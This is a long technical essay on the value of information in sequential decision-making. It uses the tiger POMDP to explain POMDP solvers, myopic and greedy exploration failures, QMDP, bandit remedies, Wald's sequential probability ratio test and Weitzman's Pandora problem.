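Suppose the game ends when the agent opens a door, and that delay doesn't shrink rewards. Opening a door immediately is worth (10 − 100)/2 = −45. If the agent listens once and hears the tiger on the left, the probability that it is there rises to 85%, and opening the right-hand door is worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. A second sound from the left makes opening that door worth 6.7, and a third makes it worth 9.4.

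Two contradictory sounds cancel out, so the belief depends only on the *lead*, which is how many more times the agent has heard the tiger on one side than on the other. The agent listens until the lead reaches some number and then opens the door on the other side.

| Lead before opening | Probability of the likelier side | Value of opening | Average number of listens | Total for one round | Earnings per step if the game repeats |
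|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | −45 | 0 | −45 | −45 |
| 1 | 85% | −6.5 | 1 | −7.5 | −3.75 |
| 2 | 97.0% | 6.7 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 1.08 |
| 3 | 99.45% | 9.4 | 4.2 | 5.2 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 99.90% | 9.9 | 5.7 | 4.2 | 0.63 |

In a single round, a lead of three is best. Waiting for a lead of four takes about 1.5 more listens but raises the value of opening by only 0.5.

In the original problem, however, a new round begins after each opening, so the agent earns more per step by opening at a lead of two than by waiting for a lead of three. Waiting adds 1.17 to the reward from each round but makes the round 1.55 steps longer. That is a gain of 0.75 per extra step, less than the 1.08 per step the agent can earn by opening at a lead of two and starting again. How much the agent should check therefore depends on what else it could do with the time.

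The best choice also depends on how many steps remain. Kaelbling and colleagues solve the repeated game for a fixed number of steps, without discounting. With two or three steps left, the agent never gains by opening a door immediately, however sure it is of the tiger's location. Opening would move the tiger and leave too little time to find it again, so the agent would spend the remaining steps listening, for a reward of −1 each. It does at least as well by listening first and opening a door on the last step. With four or more steps left, there is time for another profitable round, so an agent that is sure enough opens a door immediately.

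A planner should listen more when the tiger's penalty is larger, but not much more. In the single round, a lead of two is best when the penalty is between about 4 and 53, and a lead of three is best between about 53 and 316. Each agreeing sound divides the odds of a mistake by 5.7, so one more sound can make up for a large rise in the penalty.

When listening is right only 65% of the time, Kaelbling and colleagues find that the agent should wait for a lead of five. Building that lead takes about 15 listens on average, and the total penalty for them exceeds the reward for finding the treasure. The agent would do better to quit if it could do so without penalty, but the game has no exit. Waiting for a lead of five loses about 0.6 per step, while listening forever would lose 1 per step.

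### Why looking pays

The Bellman equation has no separate term for information. Looking pays because of the shape of V.

Any plan that the agent could fix in advance, such as "listen, then open the right-hand door if the sound comes from the left, and otherwise listen again," has one expected value if the tiger is on the left and another if it is on the right. When the agent is unsure, the plan's value is the average of these two numbers, weighted by the belief. A graph of that value against the probability that the tiger is on the left is therefore a straight line. V is the value of the best plan at each belief, so its graph follows the highest of these lines at every point. Such a graph can bend only upward, which makes it *convex*, meaning that a straight line joining any two of its points never passes below it.

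Listening replaces the agent's belief with one of two others, whose average is the original belief. On a convex graph, the average height at the two new beliefs is at least the height at the original one. This is Jensen's inequality, and here it extends Good's theorem to an agent that will keep looking and acting for many steps.

Hahsler and Kamalzadeh solve the repeated game with a discount of 0.75 in their guide to the software package *pomdp*. The graph of V has five straight pieces. V is 1.93 at even odds and 3.91 at 85%. One sound takes the agent from even odds to 85% on one side or the other, so listening is worth −1 + 0.75 × 3.91 = 1.93. If the agent listened but ignored the sound, it would stay at even odds, and listening would be worth −1 + 0.75 × 1.93 = 0.45. The difference of 1.48 is the value of the sound itself, and it comes entirely from the bend in the graph.

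Looking is worth nothing when every possible observation would leave the agent on the same straight piece of the graph. In this version, opening is best once the probability passes about 94.7%. An agent at 99.45% would fall only to 97.0% after a contrary sound, so it would open the same door anyway. This is De Lara and Gossner's condition for worthless information, applied to whole plans instead of single acts.

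### Why exact planning is hard

A plan for the tiger problem must specify an action for every sequence of sounds. With four steps to go, a plan involves 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 choices among three actions, so there are about 14 million possible plans. With five steps there are over 600 trillion. Exact algorithms keep only the plans that are best for at least one belief. In the tiger problem few plans meet that test, so the final graph needs only five pieces. In other problems the number of plans kept can grow enormously. The largest problem that Cassandra and colleagues tried in 1994 had 23 states, and their program solved it in under half an hour.

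The number of possible sequences of actions and observations grows exponentially with the number of steps, which researchers call the *curse of history*. A planner can avoid tracking these sequences by dividing the space of beliefs into a fine grid, but the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of states, which they call the *curse of dimensionality*.

No algorithm can find the best policy efficiently in every case, unless computer scientists are badly wrong about which problems are hard. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that finding the best policy is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2022) lists later proofs that even getting close to the best value is PSPACE-hard.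 When the agent acts forever with discounting, no algorithm can always determine whether some policy reaches a given value.

Golowich and colleagues rule out these worst cases by requiring that clearly different beliefs always lead to clearly different predictions about the next observation. A sensor that shows the true state half the time and a random state otherwise would meet this requirement. Old observations then soon stop mattering, so a planner can work from recent history alone. Its running time grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential, and the researchers prove that, under a standard assumption, no algorithm can do much better.

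Dobson, Jog and Shiu (2026), in *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs*, achieve a similar speed under a weaker condition. The planner must be able to guess the state from the latest observation alone and be right with probability at least ρ, whatever the state is. Over a long enough run of guesses, at least one is almost certainly right, and the history before a right guess doesn't matter. The planner can't tell which guesses were right, but it can track the probability that each was the latest right one. Engineers can also compute the best ρ for a given sensor quickly, whereas computing the corresponding number for the 2022 condition is NP-hard.

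Both results are most useful when every step gives the agent new information, but information-gathering actions matter most when some steps don't. The tiger problem fails the 2022 condition because opening a door reveals nothing about where the tiger goes next. Any sensor meets the 2026 condition with ρ equal to one divided by the number of states, since the agent can guess the state blindly, but the bound on running time grows exponentially with 1/ρ. Neither result guarantees fast planning when a robot in a large building learns nothing until it walks to the right sign.

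### Solvers that sample

To be practical, *point-based* solvers compute values only at selected beliefs rather than at all of them. In *Point-based value iteration*, Pineau, Gordon and Thrun (2003) choose these beliefs from simulated runs and keep one plan's values for each. Those values define a straight line (or, with more than two states, a flat surface) across all beliefs, so the solver can also estimate values between the selected beliefs. Hahsler and Kamalzadeh's solution, computed with a point-based method, needed only 25 beliefs.

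These solvers work out a policy before the agent starts. For very large problems, planners usually work *online*, which means choosing one action for the present belief, taking it, and then planning again. The best-known online planner is POMCP, which Silver and Veness introduced in *Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs* (2010). It builds a tree of possible futures by simulation:

1. Draw a state at random from the current belief, for example "tiger on the left."
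2. Simulate a run from that state. At each point in the tree, choose the action with the highest average result so far plus a bonus for actions that the search has seldom tried. The bonus is c√(log N / n), where N counts visits to that point, n counts tries of the action and c is a constant.
3. When the run leaves the tree, add one new point and finish the run with random actions.
4. Update the averages along the path, and repeat until time runs out.

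The agent then takes the action with the best average, observes the real result and keeps the matching part of the tree. It represents its belief as a collection of sampled states, so it needs a simulator but no table of probabilities.

The tree branches on what the agent would hear, not directly on where the tiger is. Runs with the tiger on the left and runs with it on the right both pass through the node "listened, heard left," so the average at that node includes both. The planner therefore has to use actions to gather information. If the tree branched on the tiger's position, each run could go straight to the treasure without listening.

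Silver and Veness proved that the averages converge on the true values if the starting belief is correct. They tested POMCP on a version of Battleship with about 10¹⁸ states and a version of Pac-Man with about 10⁵⁶. Early estimates can still be poor, especially for listening. The random actions that finish each run ignore what the agent has heard, so the estimates leave out the value of that information until the tree is deep enough to include the choices that depend on it.

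*DESPOT* (Ye, Somani and colleagues, 2016) adds that POMCP can be too greedy and that its worst-case running time is "extremely poor." The paper's own planner, also called DESPOT, draws a fixed number K of *scenarios*, each of which fixes a starting state and all the random numbers that decide what happens. The search tree contains every action but only the observations that occur in at least one scenario. With A actions, Z observations and D steps, its size is on the order of Aᴰ × K instead of Aᴰ × Zᴰ. A sensor with 1.5 million possible readings can produce more than 10¹⁸ sequences of three readings, but the paper reports that 500 scenarios can be enough for some large problems.

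A small sample of scenarios can mislead the planner. If the tiger happens to be on the left in every sampled scenario that contains some rare reading, the best plan for the sample will treat that reading as proof that the tiger is there. DESPOT counters this by subtracting a penalty for the size of the plan, so it keeps a branch only if the branch improves the result by more than the penalty it adds. Ye and colleagues prove that a modest number of scenarios is enough whenever some small plan is nearly optimal. They also ran the planner on a self-driving golf cart among pedestrians.

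Newer planners add learning. *Belief Embedding Tree Search* (2026) describes one, BetaZero, which guides its search with neural networks whose input is the mean and standard deviation of features of the sampled states. These summaries can omit correlations between features, which affect how much a look reveals. Suppose each of two cells has a one-half probability of holding an object. Checking one cell reveals the contents of both if exactly one holds an object, but reveals nothing about the other if the cells are independent. The means and standard deviations are the same in both cases.

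Continuous sensor readings are still difficult for planners because two simulations almost never produce the same reading, so nearly every simulation adds a new branch. Several planners limit how fast branches multiply, but *Finite-Time Analysis of MCTS in Continuous POMDP Planning* (2026) notes that existing methods have no dedicated way to guarantee performance in this setting.

### Leaving out observations that hardly matter

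When many observations are possible, the search tree grows wide, and a planner with limited time can't search it deeply. A shallow search misses benefits that arrive late, which is one reason a planner might never investigate. VOIMCP, the algorithm Laouar, Ho and Sunberg (2026) present in *Leveraging the Value of Information in POMDP Planning*, saves computation by ignoring observations wherever their value is low.

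At each belief there are two values to compare. The *closed-loop* value assumes that the agent will use its next observation, so it averages V over the updated beliefs. The *open-loop* value assumes that the agent will ignore the observation, so it takes V at the average of those beliefs. Because V is convex, the closed-loop value is never lower. The planner ignores the observation when the loss is at most a fraction κ of the closed-loop value:

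open-loop value ≥ closed-loop value − κ × |closed-loop value|

In Hahsler and Kamalzadeh's version of the tiger problem, when the tiger is equally likely to be behind either door, the value is 1.93 if the planner uses the sound it hears and 0.45 if it ignores it. Ignoring the sound would lose 77% of the value, so a planner with a small κ keeps a separate branch for each sound. When the agent is 97% sure where the tiger is, it opens a door, and whatever it hears next is noise. The two values are equal at that point, so the planner can merge the two branches without losing value.

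Computing both values everywhere would defeat the purpose, so VOIMCP compares them during the search. It gives the simulated agent two copies of every action, one followed by a normal observation and one by a blank. It then runs a search like POMCP's, but lowers the estimated value of each observing copy by the fraction κ. The blanks and the reduction apply only in the simulations. The real agent still receives every observation and updates its belief in full, so the shortcut can lead to a worse plan but never discards evidence.

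Laouar and colleagues prove that the rule changes the value by at most

κ × Rmax/(1 − γ) × (1 − γᵈ)/(1 − γ)

where Rmax is the largest gain or loss possible in one step and d is the number of steps. The bound is loose. For the tiger problem with a discount of 0.75, κ = 0.01 and a long horizon, it comes to about 16, while the value of the whole game is 1.93. It does shrink in proportion to κ. The three also prove that the search converges on the value that the rule defines, with an error that can fall as fast as one over the square root of the number of simulations. If κ shrinks suitably as the search proceeds, it converges on the true optimum.

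VOIMCP earned more reward on average than every competing planner in three simulated tasks with many possible observations: tracking a moving target, collecting valuable rocks, and tagging a moving opponent with a sensor that has about 1.5 million possible readings. Its search trees were deeper and had fewer branches at each point than those of the standard search behind POMCP. VOIMCP beat the competing planners with any κ from 0.01 to 0.2, and letting κ shrink improved its results by at most 3 to 4%.

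A planner that ignored all future observations beat the standard search on the rock task. With large, noisy sensors and little time, planning for every reading can hurt performance more than it helps. The worst-performing planner gave actions a bonus based on the entropy of their observations, and Laouar and colleagues conclude that such entropy is a poor proxy for the value of information.

These results cover only 100 to 1,000 simulations per decision, whereas Silver and Veness report running hundreds of thousands per second. The comparison also did not include DESPOT. Doubling the number of actions gives the planner more to search, which is worthwhile only if there are enough observations worth ignoring. Laouar and colleagues expect poor performance when information is valuable but the search is slow to discover this, because the search may keep choosing the copies of actions that ignore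 that information.

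## Why do short-sighted agents fail to investigate?

In the tiger problem, a planner that solves the Bellman equation listens before opening a door because the equation accounts for everything that could follow from hearing a sound. Exact planning usually takes too much computation, so most agents use a shortcut, and several popular shortcuts produce agents that don't investigate. They do so for different reasons, so a fix for one often doesn't help another.

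### Pricing one observation at a time

A *myopic* agent compares choosing now with making one more observation and then choosing. In a single round of the tiger problem where the agent can also walk away for 0, opening a door has a positive expected value only if the agent is more than 10/11 (about 91%) sure where the tiger is. After one sound it is only 85% sure, so it would still walk away whatever it heard. Listening once would therefore only reduce its reward by 1, and the myopic agent walks away without listening. A patient agent that listens until it has heard the tiger three more times behind one door than the other has an expected total reward of about 5.2.

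The agent correctly values a single sound but wrongly concludes that listening is worthless. The table gives the value of committing to listen to a batch of sounds and then either opening a door or leaving.

| Sounds | Value before cost | Value after cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | 4.98 | 2.98 |
| 3 | 5.80 | 2.80 |
| 4 | 7.71 | 3.71 |
| 5 | 8.13 | 3.13 |
| One at a time, until a lead of three | 9.40 | 5.16 |

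Just considering two sounds together would be enough to make the agent start listening.

The myopic agent stops listening too early even without the option to leave. It listens once, since opening a door with 85% confidence is much better than opening one at even odds. It then stops because a second sound looks worthless. Even if that sound contradicted the first, it would only return the agent to even odds, where its chosen door is no worse than the other. The agent opens a door with 85% confidence and expects −7.5 for the round.

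The economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz found the general pattern in 1984, and Chade and Schlee (2001) restate their theorem in *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information*. The theorem uses a number θ to measure the amount of information, with θ = 0 meaning none. It assumes that the probabilities of the possible signals change smoothly with θ, and that an agent with very little information acts much as it would with none. Under these assumptions, the first small amount of information has zero marginal value, because better signals are worth nothing to an agent that acts the same way whatever the signal, and almost nothing to one that barely adjusts its act. If larger amounts are worth something, the value of information must rise at an increasing rate over some range.

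Anyone who buys information at a fixed price per unit won't buy small quantities, and as the price falls, their demand jumps from nothing to a substantial amount. Chade and Schlee add that people will tend to specialize in producing information.

The theorem has exceptions. An agent that is indifferent between two acts can gain from even a tiny amount of information. So can an agent whose information comes as a small chance of a decisive answer. For the agent at the doors, a sound that is right 85% of the time provides 0.39 bits of information, as does a source that reveals the tiger's position 39% of the time and otherwise reveals nothing. The sound is worth nothing to the agent, while the other source is worth 3.9.

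Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, uses this freedom of form to reply. He measures the amount of information by how far it is expected to move the agent's belief, for example by the fall in entropy, and gives the agent the most useful signal of each size. The first small amount then always has positive marginal value, and returns never increase. If the agent instead gets the least useful signal of each size, the first small amount is worth nothing from almost every starting belief. So the answer depends on whether the agent can choose the form its information takes, which someone listening at a door usually can't.

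### When one step ahead is enough

Myopic rules work well when observations have diminishing returns. *Adaptive Submodularity* (Golovin and Krause, 2010) proves a precise version of this for an agent that picks items one by one and sees the result of each before picking the next. A problem is *adaptive submodular* if the expected benefit of any item never rises as the agent sees more results. If the expected benefit is also never negative, an agent that always picks the item with the largest immediate expected benefit gets at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best policy could get with the same number of picks. Under standard assumptions about computational difficulty, no efficient algorithm can guarantee more in general.

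One example is placing sensors that may turn out to be broken. A new sensor covers less new area when working sensors already surround it, so its benefit only shrinks as more are added. Another example is diagnosis, where each test rules out some of the remaining hypotheses.

The tiger problem violates the condition because the first sound is worth 0, but the second is worth 4.98 once the first has been heard. Golovin and Krause warn that their result doesn't cover items that are useful only in combination. Their extreme example is a treasure hunt in which a group of clues jointly encodes the treasure's location. The result also doesn't directly cover POMDPs in general, because actions in a POMDP can change the state.

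They note that a substitute objective sometimes has diminishing returns when the real one doesn't. Entropy reduction has diminishing returns at the doors, where the first sound removes 0.39 bits and the second removes 0.21 on average. An agent that valued reducing entropy would therefore start listening, but it would need another rule for when to stop. The 63% guarantee has the same limit, since it covers how well an agent uses a fixed number of picks, not whether those picks were worth making.

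### Expecting the uncertainty to vanish

A very different mistake comes from QMDP, a planning method that Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling (1995), in *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments*, introduced. QMDP first solves the easy version of the problem, in which the agent can always see the state. This gives Q\*(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s and acting perfectly from then on. It then averages over the present belief:

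Q(b, a) = Σₛ b(s) Q\*(s, a)

The formula amounts to assuming that the agent is uncertain now but will know the state after its next action, whatever that action is.

In the single round with the tiger, opening a door at even odds scores −45. Listening scores −1 + 10 = 9, because the planner assumes it will know where the treasure is one step later. It therefore listens until opening a door scores more than 9. This requires a probability above 99.1% that the treasure is behind that door, which the planner reaches with a lead of three. This happens to be the best policy, but the planner gives no weight to what a sound reveals and listens only because that is the least penalized way to delay.

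We can expose this by adding a "wait" action that has no penalty and reveals nothing. Waiting scores 10 (or slightly less, if delay shrinks rewards), and listening always scores 1 less than waiting, so the planner waits. Since its belief hasn't changed, it repeats the same calculation and keeps waiting forever.

| Version of the single round | Myopic agent | QMDP | Patient agent |
|---|---|---|---|
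| Listen or open a door | −7.5 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| The agent may also leave for 0 | 0 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| The agent may also wait for free | 0 | 0 | 5.2 |

*Tighter Value-Function Approximations for POMDPs* (Krale, Koops et al., 2025) uses a similar example. An agent must guess which of two equally likely states it is in, and gets a reward of 1 if it is right. It can also wait, which reveals nothing and has a 20% chance of switching the state. Waiting can't help, so the agent should guess at once, for an expected reward of 0.5. But QMDP values waiting at γ, the discount factor, which is at least 0.9 here, so an agent that followed QMDP would never guess.

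A common fix is the *fast informed bound*, which assumes that the agent learns each state one step late. Ross, Pineau and colleagues (2008), in *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs*, describe it as taking hidden states into account to some degree. In the guessing problem it lowers the score for waiting to 0.8γ, which is still too high. It doesn't help in the tiger problem either, because the tiger stays where it is. Learning its position a step late barely lowers the score, and waiting still scores 1 more than listening. Krale and colleagues lengthen the delay to two steps, which lowers the score for waiting in their example to 0.68γ², still above 0.5 for any discount they allow. They intend these numbers as upper limits to guide a more careful solver, where an overestimate does far less harm than in an agent that acts on it directly.

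QMDP would listen in the version of the tiger problem in *Hindsight is Only 50/50* (Arora, Choudhury and Scherer, 2018), because the paper's own formula scores listening at 99 and opening a door at 50. The paper says QMDP would never listen, but that fits a planner that expects its uncertainty never to change and so would see listening as a waste. It has a better example, in which a drone searches a grid for a car. The drone can climb to see every cell, with a penalty of 2, or move to a neighboring cell, with a penalty of 1. A planner that expects to know the car's position after any action has no reason to accept the larger penalty for the view. The paper also says that such planners do well in tasks where the actions that earn reward happen to supply the needed information too.

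### Always taking the option that looks best

The agents discussed above knew how their world worked, but a learner has to find out. The simplest model of this problem is the *multi-armed bandit*, named after slot machines. Each arm pays out with some unknown probability, and the learner sees only the result of the arm it pulls. A *greedy* learner always pulls the arm with the highest average payout so far.

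Suppose arm A gives a reward of 1 with probability 60% and arm B does so with probability 50%. The learner tries each arm once, then always pulls the one with the higher average. There is a 20% chance that A gives nothing on its first pull and B gives 1. A's average is then 0, and B's average will stay above 0 however badly B does later, so the learner never pulls A again. It loses 0.1 per pull on average, or about 1,000 over 10,000 pulls.

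A greedy learner corrects only some of its errors. If it overrates an arm, it pulls that arm and finds out, but it avoids an arm it underrates and so collects no evidence that it was wrong. Staying with the arm that looks best might be right when only a few pulls are left, but the greedy learner does so even with a million left.

Even a rare failure can dominate the average loss. *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Jedor et al., 2021) gives an example in which the greedy learner makes no mistake after the first pulls in 81% of runs, but has at least a 1% chance of missing the best arm. Its average loss still grows in proportion to the number of pulls.

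In *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025) identify when this happens for a learner that knows in advance that the true payoffs belong to some finite list of possibilities. Greedy learning succeeds exactly when knowing the true average of any inferior arm would prove it inferior. For example, if the learner knows that the averages of A and B add up to 1.1, then finding that B pays 0.5 reveals that A pays 0.6. Without such a link, B's 0.5 is also consistent with a world where A pays 0.3 and B is the best choice. Slivkins and colleagues call that world a *decoy*. They prove that if a decoy exists, a greedy learner that starts with one sample of each arm has a positive chance of pulling the decoy's best arm forever.

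That chance may be very small. But the positive half of the theorem is only weak support for greedy learning, because nearly any sensible method would also succeed in the cases where greedy learning does. Greedy learners do better when their circumstances lead them to explore. For example, a website that serves very different visitors may have to try many options anyway. Jedor and colleagues find a similar effect when there are many arms.

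*Optimism* is one deliberate remedy. The learner adds to each arm's average the same bonus that POMCP gives to seldom-tried actions, so the bonus for a neglected arm keeps growing. If the constant c in that bonus is √2, the learner that saw A fail and B pay tries A again by the seventh pull, even if B has paid every time.

In *posterior sampling*, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, the learner keeps a belief about each arm's payoff. Before each pull, it draws one possible payoff per arm from those beliefs and pulls the arm with the highest draw. If every payoff probability was equally likely at the start, then after arm A fails once and arm B pays once, A still has a one-in-six chance of being pulled next. Once B has been pulled many times and has paid about half the time, that chance rises to one in four and stays there until the learner tries A again.

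Both remedies can fail to investigate because they only try options that might turn out to be the best. Suppose one of 100 boxes gives a reward of 1 whenever the learner picks it, and a lamp gives no reward but shows which box it is. The lamp never gives the highest reward, so neither an optimist nor a posterior sampler will switch it on. They try the boxes one by one and waste about 50 picks on average. For the same reason, they would open one of the tiger's doors without listening first.

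Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy's *information-directed sampling* can use the lamp. For each option, the learner computes the reward it expects to lose by not picking the best one, squares that loss, and divides by the information it expects to gain about which option is best. It picks the option, or random mixture of options, with the smallest ratio. By switching on the lamp, the learner loses 1 and gains 6.6 bits, a ratio of 0.15. By trying a box, it expects to lose 0.99 and gain only 0.08 of a bit, a ratio of about 12. It therefore switches on the lamp and goes without a reward for one pick.

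### Answers that pay off much later

A planner with none of these faulty assumptions can still fail to investigate if it runs out of time before it finds the benefit of doing so. Pokharel (2024), in *Increasing the Value of Information During Planning in Uncertain Environments*, built a test called the Long Hallway. The agent is in one of two hallways that look the same. Each ends in a choice between a room worth +100 and a trap worth −100, but their positions are swapped between the hallways. A sign in a side corridor near the start tells the agent which hallway it is in. In the shorter version, the good room is at least eight actions from the sign.

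POMCP finishes each simulated run with random actions. With five actions to choose from, it produces any particular sequence of eight only once in about 390,000 tries. The few runs that reach the end are as likely to hit the trap as the good room, whatever the sign showed, so the detour to read the sign looks like a few wasted steps. In 100 trials POMCP never took the detour, and it scored 4.85 on average, while the best policy would score 88. It did worse, at −36, when Pokharel started the agent one backward step from the sign.

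Pokharel's remedy adds another bonus to the search, proportional to the largest fall in entropy found anywhere below an action in the search tree. The average reward rose to 82.35. In longer hallways, the agent with the bonus reached the good room 95% of the time, compared with 62% for POMCP. But it wasted time, and when Pokharel discounted rewards for delay, it scored −0.09, compared with 5.51 for POMCP.

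This seems to conflict with the finding by Laouar and colleagues that a planner with an entropy bonus did worst. The hallway suits such a bonus unusually well because the agent's one important uncertainty determines whether it gets +100 or −100. In an environment with many irrelevant uncertainties, the same bonus could lead the agent to investigate those.

Eck and Soh (2014), in *Online Heuristic Planning for Highly Uncertain Domains*, apply the bonus more selectively. Many planners extend their search wherever the gap between the highest and lowest possible reward is widest. When the agent knows very little, the gaps are wide everywhere, so they don't help the planner choose where to search. Eck and Soh's planner can instead favor futures in which the agent is more certain, and it switches between the two methods, using whichever is making faster progress. It usually reduces uncertainty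 first and pursues reward afterward. In highly uncertain test problems, it found a successful policy more than ten times faster than earlier planners. On other problems, it did about as well as they did.

Another approach is to reduce the number of steps the planner counts between gathering information and benefiting from it. *Information Gathering and Reward Exploitation of Subgoals for POMDPs* (Ma, 2014) describes a planner that picks out states that look important, such as places with a large reward or an informative view, and links them by *macro-actions*, sequences of moves that it treats as single actions. The planner searches in detail only around those states. If walking from the sign to the end of the hallway counts as one action, the planner needs to look only two or three choices ahead to work out the value of reading the sign.

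## When has an inquirer seen enough?

After each observation, an agent has to decide whether to make another. In the theory of *optimal stopping*, it does this by comparing the value of acting now with the expected value of continuing in the best possible way. The resources it has already used don't affect this comparison.

Let S(b) be the expected utility of the best act under belief b, and let c be the cost of one more observation. The value of holding belief b is then

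V(b) = the larger of S(b) and −c + the average of V(b′)

where b′ is the belief after the next observation. The agent stops when S(b) is at least as large as the second quantity. This is the Bellman equation with only two choices, and the lead of three in the tiger problem is one solution to it. A myopic agent puts S in place of V on the right-hand side.

### Wald's test

During the Second World War, a US Navy captain complained to the statistician Allen Wallis that tests of ordnance wasted ammunition. An experienced officer, he said, could often see after a few hundred rounds that there was no point in firing the rest. Wallis and the economist Milton Friedman couldn't turn this observation into a method, so they took the problem to Abraham Wald, who developed one.

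Suppose a coin lands heads either 60% or 40% of the time, and an experimenter has to find out which. Let α be the probability of announcing 60% when the truth is 40%, and β the probability of the opposite mistake. Wald's *sequential probability ratio test* works as follows:

1. Start with a ratio of 1. After each toss, multiply it by the probability of that result if the coin is a 60% coin, divided by its probability if the coin is a 40% coin. Heads multiplies the ratio by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and tails divides it by 1.5.
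2. Announce 60% if the ratio reaches an upper boundary A, announce 40% if it falls to a lower boundary B, and otherwise toss again.
3. To find A, consider every sequence of tosses that ends at the upper boundary. Each is at least A times as probable with a 60% coin as with a 40% coin. Adding up their probabilities gives 1 − β for the 60% coin and α for the 40% coin, so 1 − β is at least Aα, and A is at most (1 − β)/α.
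4. The same argument for sequences that end at the lower boundary shows that B is at least β/(1 − α).

Wald used these two limits as the boundaries. The ratio usually jumps past a boundary instead of landing on it, so the true error rates differ a little from their targets. However, the true α can't exceed its target divided by 1 − β.

If the experimenter allows a 5% chance of each error, the boundaries are 19 and 1/19. As in the tiger problem, only the lead matters, which here is the difference between the number of heads and the number of tails. A lead of seven gives a ratio of 17.1 and a lead of eight gives 25.6, so the experimenter stops when either side leads by eight, and the error rate is 3.8%.

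With a 60% coin, the lead of heads over tails grows by 0.2 per toss on average. The test ends with a lead of +8 with probability 0.962 and −8 with probability 0.038, which averages 7.4, so it takes 7.4/0.2 = 37 tosses on average. An experimenter who fixes the number of tosses in advance and goes with the majority needs about 65 tosses for a 5% error rate, and about 77 to match the test's 3.8%.

Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that no test with error rates at least as low needs fewer observations on average than the sequential test, whichever hypothesis is true. The standard result assumes independent observations from one fixed distribution and two hypotheses that each give exact probabilities for the data, and it covers only cases where one of the two is true. If the coin is fair, the test takes 64 tosses on average, hardly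 better than the fixed sample, and 36% of runs take more than 65. Even with a 60% coin, 12% of runs take more than 65 tosses.

### Where the boundaries come from

A 5% error rate is a convention. Blackwell, Arrow and Girshick (1949), in *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems*, instead derived the stopping boundaries from the cost of each observation and the cost of each wrong act. They solved the problem explicitly for the case of two possible acts, with random sampling and a constant cost per observation.

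For the coin, suppose that both biases are equally likely at the start and that both mistakes are equally bad. If we measure the cost of a mistake in tosses, the best policy is:

| Cost of a mistake | Best lead | Chance of a mistake | Average tosses | Expected total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 (guess) | 50% | 0 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 1 | 40% | 1 | 9.0 |
| 100 | 4 | 16.5% | 13.4 | 29.9 |
| 400 | 8 | 3.8% | 37.0 | 52.0 |
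| 1,000 | 11 | 1.1% | 53.7 | 65.2 |

A lead of eight is best when a mistake is as bad as having to make about 331 to 469 tosses. An experimenter who insists on a 5% error limit for this coin is therefore acting as if mistakes were about that bad, whether or not they are. If one mistake is worse than the other, the experimenter should require a larger lead before drawing the conclusion that risks it. Doctors' thresholds for testing and treating are uneven for the same reason.

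### When the difficulty is unknown

In both versions of the test, the boundaries stay the same no matter how long the test has run. If heads and tails are level after 200 tosses, the experimenter is back at even odds and should continue exactly as at the start. This seems stubborn because the experimenter is still certain that the coin isn't close to fair, when most people would begin to suspect that it is.

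Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki (2018), in *Speed, Accuracy, and the Optimal Timing of Choices*, drop that certainty. Their agent chooses between two items without knowing how much better one is than the other, and loses a fixed amount of utility for each unit of time it spends gathering noisy evidence about both. They prove that the difference in estimated value needed to justify stopping shrinks steadily over time and approaches zero. One reason is that each new piece of evidence moves the agent's estimates less as evidence accumulates, so it is worth less. The other is that if the items still look similar after a lot of evidence, they are probably almost equally good, so picking the wrong one would hardly matter.

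The accumulated lead in the evidence that the agent should demand also falls to zero in the end, though it may rise at first. After a long time t it is close to

1 / [2c (1/σ² + t/α²)]

where c is now the cost per unit of time, σ² is the variance of the agent's initial belief about each item's value, and α (no longer an error rate) is the amount of noise in the evidence. A larger σ means a higher boundary, so an agent should deliberate longer over two houses than over two lunches, even if the difference in value turns out to be the same.

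Only the first reason applies when the agent knows how bad a mistake would be but not how clear the evidence will be. Fudenberg and colleagues cite a 1962 result by John Bather that the boundary in this case falls in proportion to 1/√t, which is slower than 1/t. So an inquirer facing a hard question with high stakes should lower the standard of proof over time, but more slowly than one choosing between two similar meals.

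The shape of the boundary affects how accuracy changes with decision time, which psychologists can test. Under a constant boundary, late answers are as accurate as early ones. An experimenter who stops at a lead of eight is right 96.2% of the time, whether that took 8 tosses or 200. In Fudenberg and colleagues' model, slow decisions are less accurate on average, even though the slow decider has seen more evidence, because slow decisions tend to be the hard ones. Many laboratory experiments find this pattern. In data from one experiment on choices between items, Fudenberg and colleagues' approximate boundary described more of the subjects than either a constant boundary or an exponentially falling one.

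### Searching among options

Unlike a coin-tosser, who has one source of evidence, someone looking for a job, a supplier or a new technology has many, and must choose which to investigate next as well as when to stop. Weitzman (1979) solved a version of this problem, which he called Pandora's problem, in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*. Each closed box holds an unknown reward and costs something to open. The searcher can open boxes in any order and keeps only the best reward found.

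Weitzman gives each box a *reservation price* z. It is the sure reward that would leave the searcher indifferent between keeping that reward and paying to open the box. If the box costs c and contains x, then z solves

c = the average of (x − z), counting cases where x is below z as 0

The searcher opens boxes in descending order of reservation price and stops once the best reward found so far exceeds the reservation price of every unopened box. Each box's reservation price depends only on that box, so the searcher doesn't have to compare every possible order.

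Weitzman's example is a firm that could develop two cheaper ways to make a product but would use only one. Developing the alpha process costs 15 and will save either 100 or 55, with equal probability. Developing omega costs 20 and will save 240 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing. (His version also includes delays and interest, which don't change the order.) Developed alone, alpha would save an average of 62.5 after its development cost, and omega 28. But alpha's reservation price is 70, since 0.5 × (100 − 70) = 15, and omega's is 140, since 0.2 × (240 − 140) = 20. The firm should try omega first.

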